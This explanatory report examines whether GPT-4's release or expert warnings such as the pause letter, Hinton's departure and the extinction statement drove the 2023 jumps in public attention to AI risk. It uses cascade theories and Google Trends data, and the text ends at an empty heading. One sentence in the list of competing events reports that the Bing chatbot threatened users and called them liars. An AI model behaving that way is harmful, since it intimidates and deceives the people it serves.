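# Model Releases and Expert Warnings as Causes of the 2023 Jumps in Attention to AI Risk

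## The events of March to May 2023 and the kinds of attention they drew

In the spring of 2023 the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger humanity spread from a small circle of researchers to newspapers, opinion polls and government press briefings. Accounts usually attribute this to four events. On 14 March the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger version of the technology behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most eminent scientists, had left Google and wanted to speak about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence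 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

GPT-4 was a *capability release*, meaning the public launch of an AI system that can do noticeably more than earlier ones. The pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement were *elite endorsements*, meaning public warnings by people with standing, such as leading scientists or company heads, about an AI risk that others may have raised for years.

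Model releases and expert warnings could affect the public differently. After a release, people can see what the system does and draw their own conclusions, whereas those who hear a warning mostly have to rely on someone else's judgement. If releases caused the 2023 surges of alarm, the next surge should follow the next striking product, whatever scientists say about it. If warnings caused them, campaigners could bring about another by getting prominent experts to sign a statement.

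### What OpenAI released

OpenAI described GPT-4 as a large model that takes in text and images and produces text. The result most likely to impress outsiders was its score on a simulated bar exam, which was around the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference between the two models could be "subtle" in casual conversation, and that GPT-4 still made up facts and reasoned incorrectly at times. At first, paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model up to a cap, developers had to join a waitlist, and only one partner company was testing image input.

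Someone with a free ChatGPT account could therefore read about GPT-4 on 14 March but not try it through that account. For many people the release was a news story, as the expert warnings were, which blurs the contrast between the two a little. The business press did not present the release as alarming. *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) treated it as a move in a commercial race and described a model with impressive exam scores and familiar flaws.

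GPT-4 belongs with the releases because the new thing on 14 March was a system that people could use, and the risk documents came with it, from the company selling it. Readers who looked could find alarming material. OpenAI had engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe the model, and it published a "system card", a document setting out the model's risks and the company's countermeasures. Two weeks later, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, presented that card as a reason for a pause.

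### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Its requests to governments included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated material and liability for harm. The dangers it named ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it did not use the word "extinction".

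The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Most of the press attention went to other names, such as the two famous technologists in the title of Kahn (2023), *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Musk had warned about AI for years, so his opinion was hardly new. The letter added a specific demand with a deadline, tied to a product released two weeks earlier and backed by a Turing Award winner and well-known businessmen.

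Objections came within hours. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea", and Kahn also quoted the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who both thought the letter added to the hype about AI. Two days later, Reuters published *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which included complaints from four researchers whose work the letter cites. The criticism also spread word of the letter.

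#### 22 March or 29 March?

The letter's web page gives 22 March as the date of publication. The institute kept to that date afterwards, and in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) it counted the six months to 22 September. The traces that the letter left in public begin a week later:

- Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted the text to a discussion forum with a time stamp of 04:04 on 29 March. If the forum keeps universal time, that is just after midnight in New York.
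- Kahn's report in Fortune went up at 6:34 that morning, New York time.
- DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023), from the German broadcaster, gives Wednesday 29 March as the day of publication.
- Bengio's own research institute gives the same day for his signature, in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) offers an explanation for the gap. The letter was under embargo, but someone shared it on social media early, and pranksters added false names before the institute was ready to publish it widely. Yann LeCun, Meta's head of AI research, was briefly listed without having signed. The FAQ does not give the day of the leak. The institute most likely had the text ready on 22 March and gathered signatures privately for about a week. For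 questions about public attention, the relevant date is 29 March, or a few hours earlier on the night of 28 March.

The week between the letter's date and its press coverage can change the result of a study. Researchers often estimate an event's effect by comparing the days before it with the days after it, a span called the *event window*. If they compare seven days on each side of 22 March, the "before" week, 15 to 21 March, comes straight after GPT-4's launch, and the "after" week, 23 to 29 March, includes only one day of the letter's press coverage. This comparison would miss most of the letter's effect, even if that effect were very large.

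Daily figures for 29 March cannot separate attention to the open letter from attention to an essay that responded to it. Time magazine published the essay at 6:01 that evening, under twelve hours after Kahn's report. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned about AI since the early 2000s. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023) opened with the "open letter published today", which Yudkowsky said he had not signed because it understated the problem.

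People at the time were already conflating them. In the White House (2023) transcript of a 30 March press briefing, a reporter asks the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the thousand people who want AI regulated, and Jean-Pierre identifies this as "the letter that was released yesterday". The reporter then quotes a claim from an expert at Yudkowsky's institute that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". That expert had refused to sign the letter, but Jean-Pierre answers that the White House has seen the letter and understands its authors' concerns.

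The reported signature counts are too inconsistent to show how quickly interest grew. Business Insider counted 1,125 names when it reported on Yudkowsky's essay, and Reuters counted more than 1,800 on Friday 31 March. The same day, Akhil's newsletter gave a total of over 30,000, close to the 31,810 now on the letter's page. The higher figure presumably included unchecked names.

### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

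According to Metz (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, Hinton gave notice in April and spoke by telephone to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, on the Thursday before the article appeared. The public learned of his resignation on Monday 1 May. Hinton was 75 and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for work on neural networks, the method on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 are based. He had not signed the pause letter or a second open letter from that spring, so he added a new voice to that spring's warnings. Until recently, he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

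Hinton disputed one implication of the story the same day. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quoted his tweet that he had left so that he "could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had acted very responsibly. His resignation counts as an elite endorsement because he warned about AI as he left, and he continued to do so. Two days after the Times article, he told a technology conference "I'm sounding the alarm", as MIT Sloan reported. The event therefore lasted at least three days, and on the fourth the heads of several AI companies went to the White House.

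The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence, which says that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton, Bengio, and the chief executives of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also notes that no leader from Meta had signed. The organisers had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

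Unlike the pause letter, the extinction statement drew signatures from the heads of leading labs. Few people at those labs had signed the pause letter, as Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, and Altman had criticised it for lacking technical detail. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that the new statement attracted such people because it asked nothing of them. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said more generously that it was short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign it. Both explanations can be true. The statement focused on extinction and committed its signatories to no policy, whereas the pause letter covered a broad mix of dangers and proposed a detailed policy.

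The warnings were not independent of each other. Bengio signed both the pause letter and the Center's one-sentence statement. Hendrycks, whose research the letter cites, had defended the letter to Reuters. Roose reported that the Center first showed its statement to a few experts, including Hinton, before it reached staff at the labs.

### What else was going on

Several other events could have moved public attention in the same months.

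| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Capability release |
| February 2023 | Microsoft adds a chatbot to its Bing search engine; Google announces its rival, Bard | Capability release |
| **14 March** | **OpenAI releases GPT-4**; Anthropic introduces its model Claude the same day | Capability release |
| **29 March** | **The pause letter becomes public**; Time publishes Yudkowsky's essay | Elite endorsement |
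| 30 March | AutoGPT appears, a free program that uses language models to pursue goals in steps | Capability release |
| **1 May** | **The New York Times reports Hinton's departure** | Elite endorsement |
| 4 May | Heads of AI companies meet the president and vice president at the White House | Government event |
| 16 May | Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee and asks for regulation | Government event and warning |
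| **30 May** | **The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement** | Elite endorsement |

Some of these make it hard to isolate the four. The Bing chatbot became notorious for threatening users and calling them liars, so a product could frighten people without any scientist being involved. Altman's testimony was a warning from a company head and arguably belongs with the elite endorsements. On 30 May itself, the chipmaker Nvidia reached a market value of a trillion dollars, which gave people a reason unrelated to extinction to look up AI.

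### Four things that can rise

"Attention to AI risk" covers several quantities that need not move together. *Attention* in the narrow sense is how much people search for, report on or talk about a subject, whatever they believe about it. *Spontaneous awareness* is the share of people who name AI unprompted when a pollster asks what could cause human extinction. *Prompted concern* is the share who say they are worried when the pollster names AI. The *estimated probability of extinction* is the number people give when asked how likely extinction is.

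Meyer's article on the extinction statement is an example of attention without belief. A count of news stories about AI and extinction would include it, but Meyer wrote that he remained sceptical and worried more about slow damage to society of the kind social media does.

A hypothetical woman has always found AI a little worrying but seldom thinks about it. When a pollster asks her in January what might wipe out humanity, she names nuclear war and climate change. Asked whether AI worries her, she says yes, somewhat. By June she has heard about the extinction statement and names AI unprompted, but she is still only somewhat worried, so her spontaneous awareness has changed while her prompted concern has stayed the same. If she also reads that Hinton now expects smarter-than-human machines much sooner than he used to, she may worry more because the danger seems closer, even if she thinks it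 no more likely than before.

Even at the time, different people credited different events. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the day of the extinction statement, dated the growth of concern from the launch of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute gave two accounts of its own letter. In the FAQ of 31 March, its staff felt that the letter had "given voice to a huge undercurrent of concern", which implies that the concern already existed. In the September press release, the institute said the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk".

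The release of GPT-4, the warnings or both may have moved each of these measures, and the cause may differ from one measure to the next. If both contributed, their effects may simply have added up, or people may have listened to the warnings only because they had just seen what the new systems could do.

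## What cascade models predict about triggering events

A warning can make the next warning easier to give and easier to believe. If that happened in 2023, one early event may have caused most of what followed, even if it was minor. Social scientists developed several theories of such chain reactions long before GPT-4, mostly to explain riots, fashions and chemical scares. The *trigger* is the event that people credit with starting the chain. The theories disagree about what passes from one person to the next, and therefore about what makes a good trigger.

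### Repetition and reputation

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) begins with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge a danger more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. A claim that people hear often is easy to recall and therefore seems more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing loop an *availability cascade*.

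People join a cascade for two reasons. One is informational, since others seem to believe the claim and presumably know something. The other is reputational, since people who disagree in public lose approval, whatever they think in private. The two motives can reinforce each other, as Kuran and Sunstein show with an imaginary scene at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. Two residents say that the place is dangerous. A third doubts it but agrees aloud so that nobody will think him stupid or callous. A fourth hears all three, doesn't know that one is pretending, and becomes sincerely alarmed.

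As the cascade grows, some doubters go quiet, and the rest start to wonder what they have missed. If the alarm of 2023 was an availability cascade, open criticism of the warnings should have become rarer from March to June, which is fairly easy to check. Criticism was plentiful at the start, when critics attacked the pause letter within hours.

According to Kuran and Sunstein, a striking event usually sets off the cascade, and it is often helped along by "availability entrepreneurs", people who promote a claim by focusing public attention on particular incidents and one interpretation of them. They may work in government, the media, business or a nonprofit, and many sincerely believe what they promote. Their campaigns sometimes do good by getting people to discuss a neglected problem. The organisations behind the pause letter and the extinction statement fit the description, but that is not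 evidence that they were right or wrong.

The entrepreneurs can start a scare only if enough people are already receptive. In 1990s America, a scare about nuclear power could spread much more easily than one about candles on the dinner table. Even a receptive public may not become alarmed, because the same evidence can support very different beliefs depending on whether a cascade happens to start. Kuran and Sunstein suggest this as a reason the French accepted nuclear power while many Americans feared it.

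The theory can explain the 2023 jumps in attention in two ways. GPT-4 may have been the striking event, which campaigners then interpreted for the public. Or GPT-4 may only have made people receptive, and the pause letter started the cascade. The order of events is the same in both explanations, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

The theory is more definite about later endorsements. Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which repetition alone made statements seem truer, and conclude that one person repeating a claim can have the same effect as another person endorsing it. On this view, Yoshua Bengio's signature on the extinction statement added to the alarm even though he had already signed the pause letter.

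### Copying other people's conclusions

Repetition has no such effect in the model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). The people in the model are perfectly rational, have no wish to conform, and decide one after another whether to adopt some behaviour. Each has a piece of private evidence, a "signal", and sees what earlier people chose but not their evidence. An *informational cascade* begins when the next person's best choice is to copy the others, whatever that person's own signal is.

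Suppose people decide in turn whether to endorse the claim that AI is seriously dangerous. The odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 1. Each person has looked into the matter a little and formed an impression that is right 70% of the time. An impression of danger is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by that amount. An impression of safety divides them by the same amount.

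1. The first person has an impression of danger, which makes the odds 2.3 to 1, and endorses the claim. Everyone else can infer what the impression was.
2. The second person also has an impression of danger and endorses. Observers can now infer two such impressions, and the odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1. That is a probability of 84%.
3. The third person has an impression of safety. This brings the odds down to 5.4 ÷ 2.3, which is 2.3 to 1. The third person is still 70% confident that the claim is true, and endorses it.
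4. The fourth person knows that the third would have endorsed either way, and so learns nothing from the third endorsement. The odds are still 5.4 to 1, and the fourth person endorses too.

The thousandth person is in the same position as the fourth, so a list of a thousand names contains the evidence of only two people. If ten people had instead written down their impressions separately, and all ten impressions had pointed to danger, the odds of danger would be nearly 4,800 to 1. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of this research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, describes the result as a complete blockage of learning.

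The arithmetic applies when people whose evidence is evenly balanced go with their own impression. In the 1992 model they toss a coin, so the second endorsement may reflect only the toss. Two endorsements then give odds of about 3.1 to 1, and a third person with an impression of safety is 57% confident that the claim is true and still endorses it. Cascades start quickly under the coin-toss rule: after ten people, the chance that none has begun is below 0.1%. If each person's impression is right with probability p, the share of cascades that settle on the correct answer is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. With p at 0.7, this is about 75%, and the other 25% settle on the wrong answer.

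An expert can start a cascade sooner. If the first person to endorse a view is right 80% of the time, the odds that the view is correct are 4 to 1 after that endorsement. A second person whose own signal is right 70% of the time and points the other way still faces odds of 1.7 to 1 in favour of the view, and so follows the expert. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such experts fashion leaders and advise anyone who wants to change a community's behaviour to persuade its leaders early. They add that looking for grand causes can be futile when chance early events have decided an outcome.

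By the same arithmetic, an expert who speaks late can still change people's beliefs. When the crowd's choices imply odds of 5.4 to 1, someone who is right 90% of the time would still follow their own signal over the crowd if the two disagreed. Other people know this, so the expert's endorsement raises the odds to 49 to 1. Geoffrey Hinton spoke up a month after the pause letter. Whether his warning should have changed beliefs further depends on how much more knowledgeable people thought he was than the letter's signatories, several of whom were also eminent.

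Informational cascades are easy to break. Suppose that, after any number of endorsements, a public report that is right 70% of the time points to safety. The report cuts the odds of danger from 5.4:1 to 2.3:1. The next person who has an impression of safety is then at even odds and no longer has a reason to copy. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public signals in runs of 1,000 people, with signals that are right 75% of the time. With no public signals, 81% of runs ended in the correct cascade, compared with 98% when there were ten on average.

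A capability release such as GPT-4 is public evidence of the kind that can break a cascade. Before 2023 many people may have dismissed AI risk mainly because others did, and the release could have broken that cascade of dismissal. Experts would then have gone back to their own impressions, some of which were alarming. On this account, which differs from the usual one, the release made the warnings possible and the first well-known signatories started the new cascade. The model allows this account, but supporting it would require evidence that people had copied the earlier dismissal from one another.

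### Endorsers who have seen the same thing

The figure of 5.4 to 1 depends on the two endorsers having separate evidence. If both instead formed their impression from the same release and read it in the same way, their endorsements contain only one signal, and the odds are 2.3 to 1. A third person with an impression of safety is then at exactly 50% and has no reason to follow. If there is an even chance that the second endorser reacted to the same thing as the first, the odds are about 3.1 to 1, and the third person's confidence is 57%.

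People who have already looked at the release should discount these endorsements even more. They have already counted that evidence, so an endorsement that only repeats it should not change their views. Experts can still add their interpretation. A specialist who knows how GPT-4 works may notice something in its behaviour that a casual user misses, and that interpretation is private information even though the product is public. Endorsements that follow a release should therefore still count as evidence, but for less than independent ones.

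People may not apply the discount. Someone who sees a thousand signatures may take them for a thousand separate judgements and treat odds of 2.3 to 1 as if they were 5.4 to 1, or far higher. A release that many experts react to together would then make the public more alarmed than its evidence justifies.

### Crowds, thresholds and small pushes

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) models people's actions but not their beliefs. In a *threshold model*, each person acts once enough others have acted, and the number required varies from person to person.

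The best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two rioters bring in the next, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins and the riot ends there. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

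Let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower, and r(t) the share who have acted by step t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and participation stops growing when F(r) = r. Abrupt jumps can occur without an artificial spread of thresholds. Granovetter gave 100 people bell-shaped thresholds with an average of 25 and gradually increased the standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds. More than half of these crowds end with one rioter or none, because they happen to lack an instigator or anyone willing to be second.

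Either of two changes would get everyone in the stalled crowd to riot. The first is to lower everybody's threshold by one, as a frightening new product might do. The instigator then brings in both people whose threshold was 2, and everyone else follows. The second is to leave the thresholds alone and have one of the people with threshold 2 act unprompted, as a scientist with a new conviction might. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the other person with threshold 2, and again everyone follows. Both changes end with 100 rioters, so no one could tell from the final count alone whether something like a release or something like a warning had been responsible.

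People watch their own contacts more than a whole crowd, so *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) places them in a network where each person acts once a certain fraction of their contacts has acted. With a threshold of 18%, a person with five contacts acts after one of them does (20%), but a person with six waits for a second because one is only about 17%. One person can set off a cascade across the network only if the people who need just one active contact form a connected group that spans it.

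In thinly connected networks, the people with the most contacts were by far the most likely to start a large wave. In densely connected networks, nearly every wave died at once, because most people had too many contacts for any one of them to have much influence. Very rarely, a wave spread to almost the entire network. This happened once in one set of 1,000 trials, and nothing known beforehand distinguished that starter from the other 999. People with the most contacts had no great advantage as starters in these networks.

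In cascade models, the size of a trigger need not match the size of its effect. A large jump in attention after the pause letter would not prove that the letter itself was powerful, and an equally good letter a year later might have no effect. Even if attention hardly moved after GPT-4, the release could still have lowered many people's thresholds for speaking up, with no visible result until somebody did.

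Watts's threshold model fits the experts of 2023 better than it fits the public. He derived his results for cascades started by a tiny share of the network, about a thousandth or less, and a front-page story reaches a far larger share of the public on its first day. The experts know each other and could see who had signed, and some of them probably waited for others to sign before they put their names to a statement that used the word "extinction".

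### Events that seem to reveal something

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers a looser framework for explaining why accidents that do little physical harm sometimes cause enormous alarm. Scientists, journalists, campaign groups and friends all pass on news of a risk, and each strengthens or weakens the message. A large volume of coverage can raise concern whether or not it is accurate. A public dispute among experts can also raise concern if people already fear the risk, so critics of the pause letter may have added to the worry they hoped to calm.

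In this framework, an event's "signal value" matters more than its death toll. People learn little from a train wreck because they understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor suggests that nobody has the technology under control and that worse may follow. Kasperson and colleagues' examples of events with high signal value include the resignation of a regulator or company official on grounds of conscience, which people may take as a sign that managers are hiding the risks. Readers could take Hinton's departure from Google the same way, although he disputed that reading.

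So the trigger can again be small, but it is not arbitrary. Another study with almost the same title, *Social amplification of risk*, examined 128 hazard events and found that amplification did much to shape their social and economic effects, and that it varied systematically with features of the risks and the events. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that successful triggers look just like failed ones.

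### Separate responses to the same news

Perhaps people mostly responded to a *common shock*, a single public event that many people react to separately, and copied each other little. When a fire alarm goes off, a hundred people leave the building without needing to see a neighbour leave first. Kuran and Sunstein recognise this possibility. They write that if everyone were equally sensitive to new information, the result would be "a sudden collective shift by independent actors" rather than a cascade.

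Experts who respond separately to the same event may still speak at different times, which makes their responses hard to distinguish from a cascade. Somebody has to draft a letter before others can sign it, and a scientist may take weeks to leave a job. If GPT-4 alarmed a hundred experts on 14 March, their warnings would still have appeared one after another over the following months, even if none of them had paid attention to the rest. To establish copying, one would have to know whether the later experts would have spoken without the earlier ones.

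Whether a jump in attention was a cascade or a common shock is a separate question from whether a release or a warning caused it. A release can start a cascade, and a warning can be a common shock, for example if a million people read about Hinton's resignation in the newspaper and never mention it to anyone.

If common shocks explain most of the 2023 jumps in attention, the size of each response should roughly match how striking the news was and how many people it reached. A second warning should matter only to the extent that it contains new information. Attention should also drop quickly, because people aren't passing the alarm on to each other.

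*Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) tracked the views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. In its model, a view comes either from an outside push, such as the site featuring the video, or from an earlier viewer who shared it. The delay between hearing of a video and watching it is usually short but occasionally very long. The effect of an outside push soon fades if the average number of further viewers each viewer brings in is well below one, but sharing sustains interest if that average is close to one.

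After the peak, views fall in proportion to 1/t^p, where t is the time since the peak and a larger p means a faster decline. The model gives three values of p, all of which depend on θ, a number that describes the delays. Crane and Sornette estimated θ at about 0.4.

- An outside push with little sharing gives p = 1 + θ, or 1.4. Views on the tenth day after the peak are about 4% of those on the first.
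- An outside push with a lot of sharing gives p = 1 − θ, or 0.6, and the tenth day has 25% of the first day's views.
- Growth by sharing alone gives p = 1 − 2θ, or 0.2. The tenth day still has 63%, and views also climb gradually before the peak.

About a tenth of the videos had bursts of this kind, and their rates of decline clustered near the three values. Crane and Sornette also checked the views before the peak. Views of the videos with the slowest decline had indeed built up beforehand, while views of the other two groups had hardly risen.

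Web searches showed similar shapes. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the disaster of December 2004, whereas searches for "Harry Potter movie" rose before the film's release and then fell almost symmetrically. The Harry Potter example is less convincing as evidence of word of mouth, because studios announce release dates and people may search more as the day approaches without having talked to anyone. The same would apply to any AI product that people were expecting.

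Watching videos is also very different from worrying about extinction. The method needs a quiet period after each peak, and there wasn't one in 2023. News of the pause letter came only fifteen days after GPT-4's release and interrupted the decline in attention that followed the release.

The table compares the accounts. Its decay column relies on Crane and Sornette because the older theories give no decay rates, and in the models of Granovetter and Watts nobody who has joined drops out.

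| Account | Which event comes first | What later endorsements add | How fast attention decays | Whether belief moves with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability cascade | A striking release or warning, once the public is receptive | More alarm each time, even when the same people repeat themselves | Slowly, while people keep repeating the claim | Yes, though some people only profess the belief |
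| Informational cascade | An early endorsement, ideally from someone well informed | Almost nothing after the first few, unless the endorser knows much more than they did | No set rate; new public evidence can end it abruptly | At first; then belief stays level while endorsements pile up |
| Threshold models | Any small push, possibly an unremarkable one | Each can bring in the next person, but one gap stops the wave | Slowly, while people still draw each other in | Not necessarily; people can speak up without changing their minds |
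| Social amplification | An event that seems to reveal a hidden or poorly understood danger | More concern, especially when the sources are prestigious and varied | Slowly, if the alarm spreads to new groups | Usually |
| Common shock | The news that people respond to, whether a release or a warning | Only what is new in them, so little if all the endorsers are reacting to one release | Fast: about 4% of the first day's level by the tenth day | Both may jump with the news; further coverage without new information leaves belief alone |

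## Search interest, and how to separate events that fall days apart

The accounts in the table differ on how fast attention fades and what each new endorsement adds, so testing them requires a daily record of attention. The usual source is Google Trends, a free tool that shows how a search term's popularity has changed over time. Search data has an advantage over counts of signatures or public statements because people search in private, with no audience to impress. But it shows only interest, since somebody who types "AI extinction" may be frightened, amused or doing homework.

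### What Google Trends reports

Google Trends reports relative search interest rather than the number of searches. Google explains that the tool takes a sample of searches, calculates the share in a given place and period that were for the term, and scales the result from 0 to 100. The highest point in the period always scores 100. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) gives the formula as 100 × (k/n) ÷ (K/N), where k out of n searches were for the term on the day in question, and K out of N were for it at the peak.

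Suppose that "AI risk" made up 20 of every million searches on 14 March and peaked at 50 per million on 29 March. Then 14 March scores 40 and 29 March scores 100. If a researcher extends the period to include a later day with 200 per million, the same two days score 10 and 25. The Google News Initiative's *Google Trends*, a short lesson for journalists, points out that a term's line also falls whenever its share of all searches shrinks, even if the number of searches for it grows.

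The data are least reliable for rare terms, and most terms about AI risk were rare in early 2023. Google shows very low volumes as zero and adds random noise to protect privacy, which can produce spikes that correspond to no real searches. Two samples of the same rare term can also differ, though *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) shows that averaging many samples helps a good deal. Comparing a rare term with a popular one makes the data even less reliable. West (2020) explains in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* that Google rounds scores to whole numbers, so the rare term can come out as a row of zeros. If "ChatGPT" scores 100 at its peak, a term that never reaches half a percent of that volume scores zero throughout, even if searches for it have increased tenfold.

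Whether search data show a jump in interest can depend on the search term chosen. Three weeks before GPT-4 came out, Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, compared AI searches with searches for familiar topics. Since ChatGPT's launch, Americans had searched for it more than for Taylor Swift. Worldwide searches about AI had roughly tripled in under a year, to about the level of searches about birds. Searches about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, had roughly quadrupled in two years but were still about as rare as searches about colonising the moon. Stewart could not tell by eye whether ChatGPT's launch had affected them. A product can evidently interest many people in AI without leading many of them to search for its dangers, although "alignment" is a specialist's word that a newly worried person might not know.

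*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combined American searches for 20 AI terms into a monthly index of public interest. A monthly index cannot separate events in the same month, such as GPT-4's release and the pause letter in March, or Hinton's departure and the extinction statement in May. The index had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI, but that comparison used only three points in time. With three points, two unrelated series would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 61% of the time.

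Search interest also tracks the news. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* compared worldwide online news about ChatGPT with searches for it in the weeks after its launch. News coverage rose sharply from 4 December 2022, levelled off, and began climbing again on 4 January. Searches followed almost the same path, but without the news peak on 7 December. The comparison ends before any of the four events, but it suggests that search and news figures largely measure the same thing, so a jump in both after the pause letter would not be two separate confirmations of its effect.

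### Event windows and fading attention

To estimate an event's effect, researchers need a *baseline*, the level of attention there would have been without the event. They usually use the average of the preceding days. This works for an earthquake, which people were not searching for beforehand, but works badly for the pause letter because interest in GPT-4 was still fading when the letter came out.

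A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that attention consists of a constant baseline plus one spike per event, and that each spike starts at full height and then loses half of what remains every h days:

A(t) = b + S₁ × 2^(−(t − t₁)/h) + S₂ × 2^(−(t − t₂)/h) + …

A(t) is attention on day t, b is the baseline, S₁ is the height of the first event's spike, t₁ is the day of that event, and h is the *half-life*. An event adds nothing before it happens. The pause letter became public 15 days after GPT-4's release. By then, 2^(−15/7), or about 23%, of the GPT-4 spike is left if the half-life is seven days, and 2^(−5), or about 3%, if it is three days. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of events.

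| Earlier event | Later event | Days between | Left of the earlier spike, 7-day half-life | Left of the earlier spike, 3-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March | Pause letter, 29 March | 15 | 23% | 3% |
| Pause letter, 29 March | Hinton's departure, 1 May | 33 | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| Hinton's departure, 1 May | Extinction statement, 30 May | 29 | 6% | 0.1% |
| Altman's Senate testimony, 16 May | Extinction statement, 30 May | 14 | 25% | 4% |

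Hinton's departure and the extinction statement are far enough from the other main events that leftover search interest from those events is a minor problem. However, the extinction statement is too close to Altman's testimony to separate the two, and the White House meeting came three days after Hinton's departure.

Attention left over from a model release can make a later warning look weaker than it was. Suppose the baseline is 10, GPT-4 adds 40 points on its first day, the letter adds 30 on its first day, and both effects halve every seven days. Attention then averages 23.7 in the week before 29 March, including 13.7 left over from GPT-4. It averages 39.6 in the week starting 29 March, but would have averaged 16.9 without the letter. The letter therefore added an average of 22.7 points that week, but a researcher who subtracts the first week's average from the second's gets 15.9, which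 is 30% too low.

The obvious remedy is to estimate the half-life of attention and subtract what remains from the earlier event. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) examined Wikipedia page views after aircraft crashes and found that they at first fall by a steady proportion each day, as in the model, at a rate that does not depend on the number of deaths. This suggests that one half-life might work for both large and small events. But *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007), which followed a million users of a website reading thousands of news stories, concluded that the rate depends on the medium, so a half-life estimated from Wikipedia may be wrong for Google.

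A half-life fitted to the first week after GPT-4's release would probably understate how much interest was left when the letter arrived on day 15. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) reports that Wikipedia traffic after an event falls by a steady proportion for only 10 or 11 days, and then declines more slowly.

The curves that Crane and Sornette found for YouTube videos differ even more. They imply that about 2% of the first day's extra attention to GPT-4 should be left on the fifteenth day if people responded mostly on their own, and about 20% if they kept passing the news on to each other. Subtracting GPT-4's share from the attention of 29 March therefore requires first deciding whether people kept passing the news on, which is one of the things the data were meant to help determine.

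The model also assumes that the spikes add up. If the letter drew more readers because GPT-4 had just come out, the model attributes all of those extra readers to the letter.

#### The letter and the Time essay

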